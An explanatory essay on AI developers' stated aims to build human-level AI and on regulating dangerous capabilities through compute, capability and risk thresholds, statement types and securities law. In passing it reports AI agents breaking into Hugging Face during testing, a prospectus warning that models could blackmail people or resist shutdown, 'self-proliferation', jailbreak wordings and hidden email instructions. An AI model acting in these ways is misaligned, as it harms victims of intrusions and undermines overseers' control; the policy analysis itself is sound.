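# Developers' commitments to build human-level AI and the regulation of dangerous capabilities

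## Human-level AI, dangerous capabilities and the thresholds that link them

Several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that they intend to build systems as capable as people at most kinds of work. Some have named dates, and some have said that they have already succeeded. The laws that bind these companies mostly depend instead on how much computing power was used to train a model, or on whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as break into a computer network. Anyone who hears that a company is close to human-level AI therefore needs some vocabulary to decide whether to believe it and what duty, if any, should follow.

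### What frontier developers build

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how these companies develop AI. In pre-training, the company feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Finally, the company adds other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, to make a system that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. Companies also use models internally, and outsiders know little about that use.

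A model's capabilities keep changing through all of these stages. Better tools and extra computing time to reason before answering both improve its performance. A measure of the computation used in training misses much of this.

Human-level capability means performance that matches people's across a broad range of mental tasks, though definitions differ on how broad the range is and which people are the benchmark. The industry usually calls AI with this capability artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The definition in OpenAI's charter is much less broad, requiring only that highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best people in nearly every field, though some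 laws and politicians use the word more loosely. A developer sets itself a public target when it publishes a statement that it intends to build AGI or superintelligence, with or without a date.

Progress towards such a target is uneven. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", because the same systems that answered expert-level science questions could fail to count the objects in a picture. Particular gaps can close within months, but the unevenness still makes it hard to sum up a system's ability in a single score, as a claim to have reached human level in effect does.

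### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted outside human control. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) contains an early list of nine, including attacking computer systems, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, and "self-proliferation", which covers a model's ability to break out of its local environment and pay for its own computing. The paper focuses on very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

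One entry, AI development, is also an ordinary business aim, while most of the others are capabilities no company would advertise. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI. When this cycle repeats, it is usually called recursive self-improvement.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do. A capability evaluation, which is a test or set of tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities, addresses only the first. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues its own aims. By this rule, a model whose tests show such abilities counts as highly dangerous even if it behaves well in normal use.

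Whether an ability is dangerous also depends on who uses it and for what. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for combining such tests into one profile, points out that the definition needs a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what they are trying to do. The definition also needs a baseline, because what matters is the marginal risk, the increase over what people could already do without the model. If anyone can find the recipe for a weapon in a library, a model that repeats the recipe adds little.

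### The 2023 case for regulating frontier models

The idea of basing law on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Its twenty-four authors came from think tanks, universities and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wrote about highly capable general models that "could" have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the duties they proposed would begin before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They thought no broadly capable model of the time had such abilities yet.

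They argued that such models have three features that make them hard to regulate. First, dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add data and computation, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have appeared quite suddenly. They acknowledged that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Nobody can test for every possible skill, and users keep finding new ones after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers.

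A case from 2026 is more relevant here than word puzzles. On April 7, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in software and, unlike earlier models, also write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic had run its models against about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. The earlier Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this; the abilities "emerged" from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The case supports the 2023 worry that such abilities can arise without anyone aiming for them, but not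 the worry that they can go undetected, since Anthropic's own tests found this one before any general release.

The second feature is that a released model is hard to make safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Developers often cannot tell harmful uses from helpful ones, because writing propaganda takes the same skill as writing an office memo.

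Capabilities also spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so far more people could misuse one than build one. In February of that year, Meta gave LLaMA's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Keeping weights secret gives only partial protection, because a rival can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Bengio and colleagues say this technique can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities even from closed models.

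If all this is right, rules for particular uses of AI, in hospitals or policing for example, come too late and reach too few people. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulation to start during development, and proposed three building blocks:

- **Safety standards**, which experts, companies and civil society would write and keep revising. The first ones would cover testing for dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outsiders, matching the terms of release to the assessed risk, and watching for new information afterwards.
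- **Registration and reporting**, so that regulators know who is developing what. Audits and protection for whistleblowers would back this up.
- **Compliance**, by means ranging from voluntary certification through fines to a licence.

The paper argued that voluntary schemes would probably not be enough for frontier models, but it supported licences only for the riskiest activities and said that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. Developers might need a licence to release a model, as drug companies do for medicines. They might also need one to develop it, because a model can be stolen or used internally before release. American law already has similar rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens.

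The paper acknowledged that licences could entrench the companies that hold them, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may end up serving it. Its scheme also assumed that powerful models would go on needing resources that few can afford. The most awkward problem was that if a rule applies only to dangerous models, someone must judge a model's danger before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Some of its authors therefore preferred to define frontier development by its aim, as work intended to produce new and broad capabilities. That definition would bring the law much closer to a developer's stated goal of building human-level AI than the one the paper adopted.

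### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A law needs a trigger, a fact that someone must establish before a duty takes effect. Danger comes in degrees, so the trigger usually involves a threshold. People set these thresholds on three quantities.

A risk threshold limits the expected harm itself, which is what the public cares about. It is stated as a probability and a severity. Aviation regulators use one when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, aviation has long records and well-understood ways of failing, and frontier AI has neither. As a result, nobody can yet estimate frontier AI's risk reliably enough to compare it with a limit.

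A capability threshold is a level of a named ability at which new safeguards or duties apply. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check for that ability more easily than they can estimate a number of deaths. This is largely why companies favour capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies stating their thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches one. In principle, a company could derive these thresholds from a risk threshold by tracing how an ability could lead to harm and finding the point where the risk becomes too great. Because risk estimates are still so poor, much of that derivation is judgement. A capability threshold can also leave out context, such as how people will use the system after its release.

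A compute threshold is the amount of training computation at which duties apply, measured in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. California's SB 53, an example given by the Center for Data Innovation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Computation serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, without having to settle what counts as dangerous. But better algorithms produce more capability from the same computation, so a small model may be dangerous while a much larger one is harmless. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

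Developers' frameworks have tended to rely on capability thresholds, while regulators in the European Union and the United States have used training computation as a proxy for capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes.

### A general target and a specific danger

None of these thresholds measures whether a developer has met its public target of building a model that can match people at most work. Each danger threshold covers a specific ability, such as writing a working exploit unaided. A model can meet the target without crossing a danger threshold, or the reverse, as two hypothetical cases show.

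A model can cross a dangerous-capability threshold without being human-level AI. Suppose a small firm trains a model almost entirely on computer code. Given the address of a hospital's records server, the model finds a previously unknown flaw, writes an exploit and breaks in by morning without human help. When asked to plan a week of shifts for the hospital's nurses, it double-books half of them. The model has crossed any sensible threshold for cyberattack, but it would be absurd for the firm to announce that it had built AGI.

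Suppose a large developer sells an assistant that settles insurance claims, keeps accounts, translates contracts and plans lessons as well as the people who do those jobs, and outside testers confirm similar results across most occupations. The developer kept material on computer intrusion out of the training data, and the assistant fails every time the testers give it a known flaw and ask for an exploit. Under the wording of OpenAI's charter, the developer could fairly claim to have built AGI, provided the assistant also works autonomously enough and does somewhat better than people, even though it has crossed no cyber threshold.

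The second case is easier to overturn than the first because it depends on the word "most". Few people write exploits for a living, so a system that can't write them could still do most of the world's paid work. A definition that requires all or almost all cognitive tasks leaves much less room for such a gap. The failed test also covers only one version of the assistant at one time, and a customer who fine-tunes it on security data or connects it to better tools might get a different result.

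The first case has a partial real-life counterpart. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting its release. In testing, the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and then join those into a complete one. This one skill would have justified the same caution whether or not the model could do an accountant's job.

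General and dangerous capabilities still tend to improve together. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from broad improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which a developer pursuing AGI also needs. A public commitment to build AGI is therefore a good reason to expect dangerous capabilities and to test for them early, but it gives little idea of which will appear first or when. Anderljung and colleagues faced the same gap between general ability and specific danger when they sketched four levels of risk with an example of each. They put an assistant with human-level ability to read and synthesise large bodies of scientific literature, but no ability to produce new insights, on the second-lowest level, where no severe risk has been discovered but considerable uncertainty remains. Their example for the highest level is an assistant that could design new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic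 and order their manufacture by itself.

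## Establishing what a developer has committed itself to

A company may say that it exists to bring about AGI, that it aims to build AGI by 2028, that it expects somebody to have built AGI by 2028, or that it will stop if the work becomes too dangerous. News reports tend to describe all of these as the company's plans. They differ in what would justify accusing the company of breaking its word, so anyone who wants to act on such a statement first has to identify which kind it is.

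### Four kinds of statement

- A mission gives the purpose the company serves. It has no date, so no day comes on which an outsider can point to a failure.
- A dated target names a capability and a time by which the company means to have it. The company can miss it.
- A forecast describes what the speaker expects to happen. It can turn out wrong without anyone having broken an undertaking.
- A conditional promise commits the company to do something if a certain event occurs. Its strength depends on how precisely the company describes the event, and on who decides whether it has happened.

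A reader can classify a developer's statement by checking first for a condition on the company's own conduct, then the verb, then whether there is a date. A statement with "if" or "whenever" followed by something the company will do is a conditional promise. One with a verb such as "expect", "believe" or "may" is a forecast, even when it gives a precise date. A statement that begins "Our goal is" is a dated target if it includes a date, and otherwise something close to a mission.

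In September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company would from then on "be paced by how quickly we can make progress" on alignment and safety. Altman began the sentence with "I suspect", which makes it a forecast, though it is easy to read as a promise to slow down. If OpenAI speeds up regardless, Altman will have been mistaken but will not have broken a promise.

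A document that a developer publishes under its own name is better evidence of a commitment than an executive's answer in an interview, and both are better than a reporter's paraphrase.

### OpenAI's charter and its dates

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company commits to trying to build AGI itself, but adds that it will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this outcome. On a strict reading, OpenAI could fulfill its mission without ever building AGI.

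The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI made this commitment because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions.

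This promise would be hard to enforce even if somebody had the right to enforce it. OpenAI decides which rivals count as value-aligned and estimates their chances of success. A rival with a 60 per cent chance of success within two years would meet the typical condition, while one with the same chance within three years might not, and outsiders cannot observe the difference. The clause also applies only to a project that gets close before OpenAI does, so OpenAI never has to act on it while the company believes it is in the lead.

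Eight years later, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI without repeating the clause. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This forecast of cooperation is much weaker than a promise to stop competing. The last principle, adaptability, lets OpenAI change its positions, though Altman promises openness about when, how and why it does so. He does not say whether the principles replace the charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new document as more concerned with present politics and less with a future AGI.

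OpenAI's most specific commitments concern automated AI research. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). Asked when AGI would arrive, he answered that the term had become "hugely overloaded", and that the company would rather build the automated researcher and define what that means than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*).

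The March 2028 date has since changed kind twice:

1. In October 2025 Altman called it "our goal", which makes it a dated target. The Information nevertheless reported both dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.
2. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, kept an automated researcher as one of the company's three main goals but attached the date to something softer. Their "internal belief" was that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with its own researchers. That is a forecast.
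3. In September 2026 the target returned. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and claims on the company's own measurements that the intern target has been met.

Suppose that in March 2028 AI systems do a third of OpenAI's research and people direct all of it. OpenAI could fairly claim to have been right under the June wording, but it would probably have fallen short of the October wording. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to the date therefore needs a record of all three versions and the day each appeared.

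The other two goals in *Built for broad benefit*, to accelerate the economy and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", have no dates. In interviews with TIME in August 2026 for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), Altman spoke of an "internal" AGI by the end of the year. This is best read as a chief executive's forecast, since OpenAI's own document from the following month contains no such date. Outsiders also could not check the claim in the usual way, because they cannot try a system that the company has not released.

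### Other developers

Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. That mission does not mention human-level AI, but in a March 2025 submission to the White House, the company wrote that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027.

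Anthropic's plans are clearest in the document it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A reader who looked only at the company's mission would miss this. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other companies do, but will accept other measures to slow development only if the whole industry does.

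xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, belongs to the rocket maker SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. xAI's stated purpose is to understand the universe. In SpaceX's filing, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), the company expects the next generation of its Grok model to reach "multiple trillions of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model. xAI could prove that it had reached that size simply by counting, but the count would reveal little about what the model can do. Musk has been readier to talk about ability, and predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years.

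The remaining developers mostly have missions. Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away, but this was a forecast about the field and didn't commit the company to a deadline. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable systems that stay under human control. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has said that its one goal and one product is a safe superintelligence. It also undertook to keep safety ahead of capability, but didn't explain how anyone would measure whether it had.

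Chinese developers have been just as open about the aim. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, called AGI the company's destination in a 2024 interview. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the primary objective of the company's AI work. Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, also presents itself as pursuing AGI.

| Developer | Wording, quoted or in substance | Date of statement | Kind |
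|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | 2018 | Mission |
| OpenAI | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first, and assist it | 2018 | Conditional promise |
| OpenAI | "Automated AI research intern" by September 2026 | October 2025 | Dated target |
| OpenAI | "True automated AI researcher" by March 2028 | October 2025; restated September 2026 | Dated target |
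| OpenAI | AI "may" do a significant fraction of research by March 2028 | June 2026 | Forecast |
| OpenAI | "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" | June 2026 | Mission |
| OpenAI | AGI inside the company by the end of 2026 | August 2026 | Forecast |
| OpenAI | Respond to an unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping | September 2026 | Conditional promise |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | Forecast |
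| Anthropic | Secure AI's benefits and mitigate its risks | October 2026 | Mission |
| xAI | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably within two years | April 2024 | Forecast |
| xAI | Next Grok model with "multiple trillions of parameters" | 2026 | Forecast, of size only |
| Google DeepMind | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Undated | Mission |
| Google DeepMind | AGI in perhaps five to ten years | 2025 | Forecast |
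| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | July 2025 | Mission |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | November 2025 | Mission |
| Safe Superintelligence | One goal and one product, a safe superintelligence | June 2024 | Mission |
| DeepSeek | AGI as the company's destination | 2024 | Mission |
| Alibaba | AGI as the primary objective of its AI work | February 2025 | Mission |
| Zhipu | Pursuit of AGI | 2026 | Mission |

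Of all these, only the OpenAI entries include a day by which the company itself means to have built something.

### The legal force of a mission

A mission stated on a company's website is not legally binding, but it can gain legal force if the company writes it into its founding documents, as OpenAI did when it began as a nonprofit. OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation give its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and rule out "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, argued that these words created a legally protected charitable purpose. It urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from restructuring in a way that would end the nonprofit's control.

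The two officials had leverage over OpenAI. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control, and OpenAI agreed to terms with the officials that require the new company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. An attorney general can enforce terms like these, but an ordinary member of the public generally cannot. OpenAI states in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is the legal duty a trustee owes to a beneficiary, but humanity has no standing to sue if OpenAI breaches it.

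A developer may also shorten its official wording. American nonprofits describe their mission in their yearly tax returns, and Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In 2024 OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one and removed the word "safety".

Public benefit status, which Anthropic also has, is weaker than a charitable purpose. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and the public benefit named in its certificate. In a listed company, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over how directors strike this balance. Nobody can use the status to make a company build AGI, or stop building it, by a given date. Companies can also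 give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which Musk had founded as a benefit corporation, had dropped it within about a year.

At Anthropic, the people who wrote the company's purpose keep much of the power to hold it to that purpose. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a report in The Register that the seven co-founders will keep 50.1 per cent of shareholders' votes, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, will appoint a majority of the board. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks it serves good governance more than AI safety. At SpaceX, Musk's shares alone elect a majority of the board, according to the company's *S-1/A*, so what he announces for xAI is close to a statement by the company, whether or not any official document repeats it.

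### Targets and forecasts in front of investors and customers

A company publishes a prospectus to describe itself to people who may buy its shares. SpaceX and Anthropic have each published one. OpenAI has not, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its share sale in 2027. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in the registration document that contains its prospectus, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. This liability makes a prospectus the most reliable source on a developer's plans, but also the most heavily hedged.

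Companies hedge most in the list of risk factors, which securities law requires and which, as Wang (2026) reported for Reuters, also shields them from later liability. SpaceX's list was far more cautious about data centres in space and settlements on Mars than Musk had been in public. The Register reported that Anthropic warned investors its models could blackmail people, resist shutdown or create "existential risks" to society. Such a warning is poor evidence of what Anthropic thinks likely, because its lawyers would include it either way. Mowshowitz finds that the filing treats existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The description of "closing the loop" deserves more weight, because there the company is explaining how it expects to beat its rivals.

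Omissions from a prospectus can matter as well. In March 2026 Musk posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a run of departures. SpaceX's filing did not mention the post, and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders, objected to the omission. A regulator could likewise compare what a developer tells the public about AGI with what it tells investors.

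American securities law also applies to interviews and posts. Rule 10b-5 forbids materially misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies such as OpenAI. A speaker violates it only by knowing that the statement was misleading or being reckless about it, so an honest forecast that fails is not fraud. A 1995 statute also protects listed companies' forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, although it excludes initial public offerings. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a statement of opinion in a registration document can mislead if the speaker does not hold the opinion or leaves out facts that undercut its basis.

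Altman spoke of having AGI inside OpenAI by the end of 2026. Missing that date would not by itself create liability. A case might exist if investors bought shares because of the remark while Altman knew of test results that made it implausible. Even then, because "AGI" has so many meanings, a court might dismiss the remark as puffery, the legal term for boasting too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. The phrase "an automated research intern by September 2026" is less vague, which makes it legally riskier for the company and more useful to everyone else.

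Consumer law deals mainly with products on sale. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that would mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed as well as a human one. By the same reasoning, a developer needs evidence if it sells a model as equal to a professional accountant, but not if it only hopes to build such a model.

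### Promises that depend on an event

A promise is enforceable as a contract only if somebody gave something in return for it. Nobody gave anything for the promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a rival, and OpenAI left the specifics to agreements it would negotiate later. The term "AGI" once had contractual force between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, but it no longer does.

California's SB 53 gives some conditional promises more force. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they are following their published safety frameworks, including any promise in them to pause. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI's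 September 2026 promise to respond to unacceptable risks, including by slowing or stopping, is arguably a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer that published such a promise with no intention of keeping it would risk a penalty, even if no contract bound it to the promise.

### Marketing or evidence of intent

A common view is that developers' statements about AGI deserve little attention from regulators because they are advertising. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took his remarks to confirm that AGI had become a marketing term, which the company had every reason to exploit.

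Companies also put their missions aside when business requires it. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* describes a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of AGI to survive. The Decoder interprets the 2026 principles partly as a reply to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. On this view, a regulator who relies on a company's mission statement should expect the company to rewrite it whenever convenient.

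These are good reasons to ignore the label, but much weaker reasons to doubt the specific statements, because the companies are spending money and reorganising their work in line with those statements. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI estimated in its September 2026 report that its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human work. The "code red" may have lowered AGI's priority for a while, but by the following June an automated researcher was first among OpenAI's goals.

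A statement can also be both sincere and good for sales. A company that raises billions by promising to automate its research then has investors who expect it to try, so advertising the goal helps create the intent to pursue it.

A regulator should treat "we are building AGI" as weak evidence of anything in particular, but "we aim to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028" as strong evidence of where the company is putting its effort, though not as evidence that it will succeed. The second statement is enough to justify asking how the company will test whether it has succeeded, what safeguards it will have in place beforehand, and who inside it can halt the work. Because the statement gives a date, an agency could demand the answers during 2027.

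A developer's silence about a goal proves even less about its commitments than a boast does. Nothing in Anthropic's one-sentence mission suggests recursive self-improvement, although the company's business plan depends on it. If developers were questioned only about the ambitions they declared, they would soon learn to declare fewer.

### Why build it, and what would make you stop

Several developers warn that badly controlled AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, yet they continue to build more capable systems. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Continuing may still be defensible, but only for particular reasons, and critics argue that the developers should publish those reasons and the observations that would undermine them.

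The usual reasons for building AGI imply different conditions for stopping. If a company builds AGI because less careful rivals would otherwise get there first, a reliable agreement that bound those rivals should be enough to make it stop. If it needs capable AI to work out how to control AI, which is Altman and Pachocki's argument for an automated researcher, it should stop once it finds that its systems are becoming more capable faster than they help to make themselves safe. The benefits alone are a weaker reason. Cures and economic growth would still be available after a twenty-year delay, except to the people who died waiting, so this argument supports haste only for someone who gives those people great weight or thinks the danger is small.

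The existing statements are incomplete by this standard. OpenAI has given reasons, but it promises to stop at an "unacceptable safety risk", and OpenAI decides what is unacceptable. It has acted on this promise at least once, when it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Some other research continued during the pause.

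OpenAI's restriction of Astra suggests that a company should also specify what it will stop, because a promise that covered only the model in question would not slow the company much. In August 2026 OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent. The computing power used for other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss, so OpenAI's research as a whole continued at nearly the same scale.

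Developers have a commercial reason to avoid such candour. A company that admitted to a one-in-ten chance of killing a billion people might lose customers to a competitor that called the whole subject scaremongering. The size of this effect is unclear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome as high as 25 per cent, and Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. If candour does drive customers away, that is an argument for a legal requirement, because a rule that covered every frontier developer would leave none of them at a disadvantage. It would also spare them the antitrust questions that might arise if they agreed to publish together.

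A company statement would add to what chief executives already say in interviews, although others doubt this. The company as a whole would have approved it, outsiders could compare it from year to year, and SB 53 and securities law could apply to it more easily than to a remark on a podcast.

The more serious worry is that companies would respond with boilerplate. Anthropic's prospectus contains 94 pages of risks, by Parekh's count, and a compulsory explanation of why a company builds AGI could easily become another page of the same. A useful rule would have to require details that lawyers cannot easily make vague. The company would have to state what capability it intends to build and how it will determine that it has built it, when it expects to do so, how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and what it counts as one, what observation would make it stop, and who would give the order. OpenAI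 already accepts a small part of this. In the September 2026 report, it called for it and other companies to be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

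## Turning "human-level" into a definition that can be tested

A company that had to state what it intends to build, and how it will know that it has built it, would need a definition that outsiders could apply and get the same answer. Many definitions of AGI amount to a single sentence, roughly "as good as people at most tasks", which leaves five choices open:

- Which tasks count. Paid work is a different list from the mental abilities that psychologists test, and physical work may or may not belong.
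- Which people are the yardstick. A model can beat the average adult at contract law and still lose to every contract lawyer.
- Whether the model must succeed on average or every time.
- How much help it may have, either from people who correct it or from software around it.
- What share of the tasks counts as "most".

### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition limits the tasks to those with economic value and requires the system to do them largely by itself, but it leaves open which humans the system must outperform, how consistently it must do so, and how much work counts as "most".

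Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed this definition along with eight others. They liked that it depends on what a system can do, not how it works, and that economic value can be measured. But some parts of intelligence, such as emotional insight, have no clear price. A system also creates economic value only when somebody uses it. A model that could do all of a notary's work would add no economic value in a country that requires notaries to be human. Morris and colleagues would count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has let it do so.

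Physical work is a bigger gap. Taken literally, "economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, which suggested to them that the company did not mean to include physical work.

"Outperform humans" is just as vague, because it could mean outperforming the typical bookkeeper or nearly all bookkeepers. Morris and colleagues chose the stricter reading and matched OpenAI's definition to the 99th percentile of skilled adults. A company that wanted to announce AGI early would compare its model with the typical worker.

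### Google DeepMind's levels

The same 2023 paper contains Google DeepMind's own proposal, "Levels of AGI", which replaces the single threshold with a scale. At Level 1, "Emerging", a system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 ("Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso") start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. At Level 5, the system outperforms everyone. The comparison group depends on the task. For writing English, it includes only people who are fluent in English.

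The tasks are mental ones, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most of them. A model that writes code like an expert but does nearly everything else like a beginner is therefore rated Level 1, the level Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023. They rated autonomy on a separate scale because people may choose to supervise even a very capable system closely.

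Nobody can use this definition as a test yet, because the paper has no list of tasks and no figure for "most". Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people are also better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent.

Later papers summarize even the 2023 rating differently. The grid lists the language models of the time as "Competent Narrow AI" for a few tasks, such as short essays, and as "Emerging AGI" overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that systems of around 2024 reached "Emerging AGI", while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the rating as competent narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI".

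Percentiles also need good data on people, which benchmarks often lack. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and provide poor comparisons between models and people. For example, ReliabilityBench's human results come from 189 residents of the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78, but *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that the dataset has no information about individuals, so researchers can't compare a model with a subgroup such as graduates.

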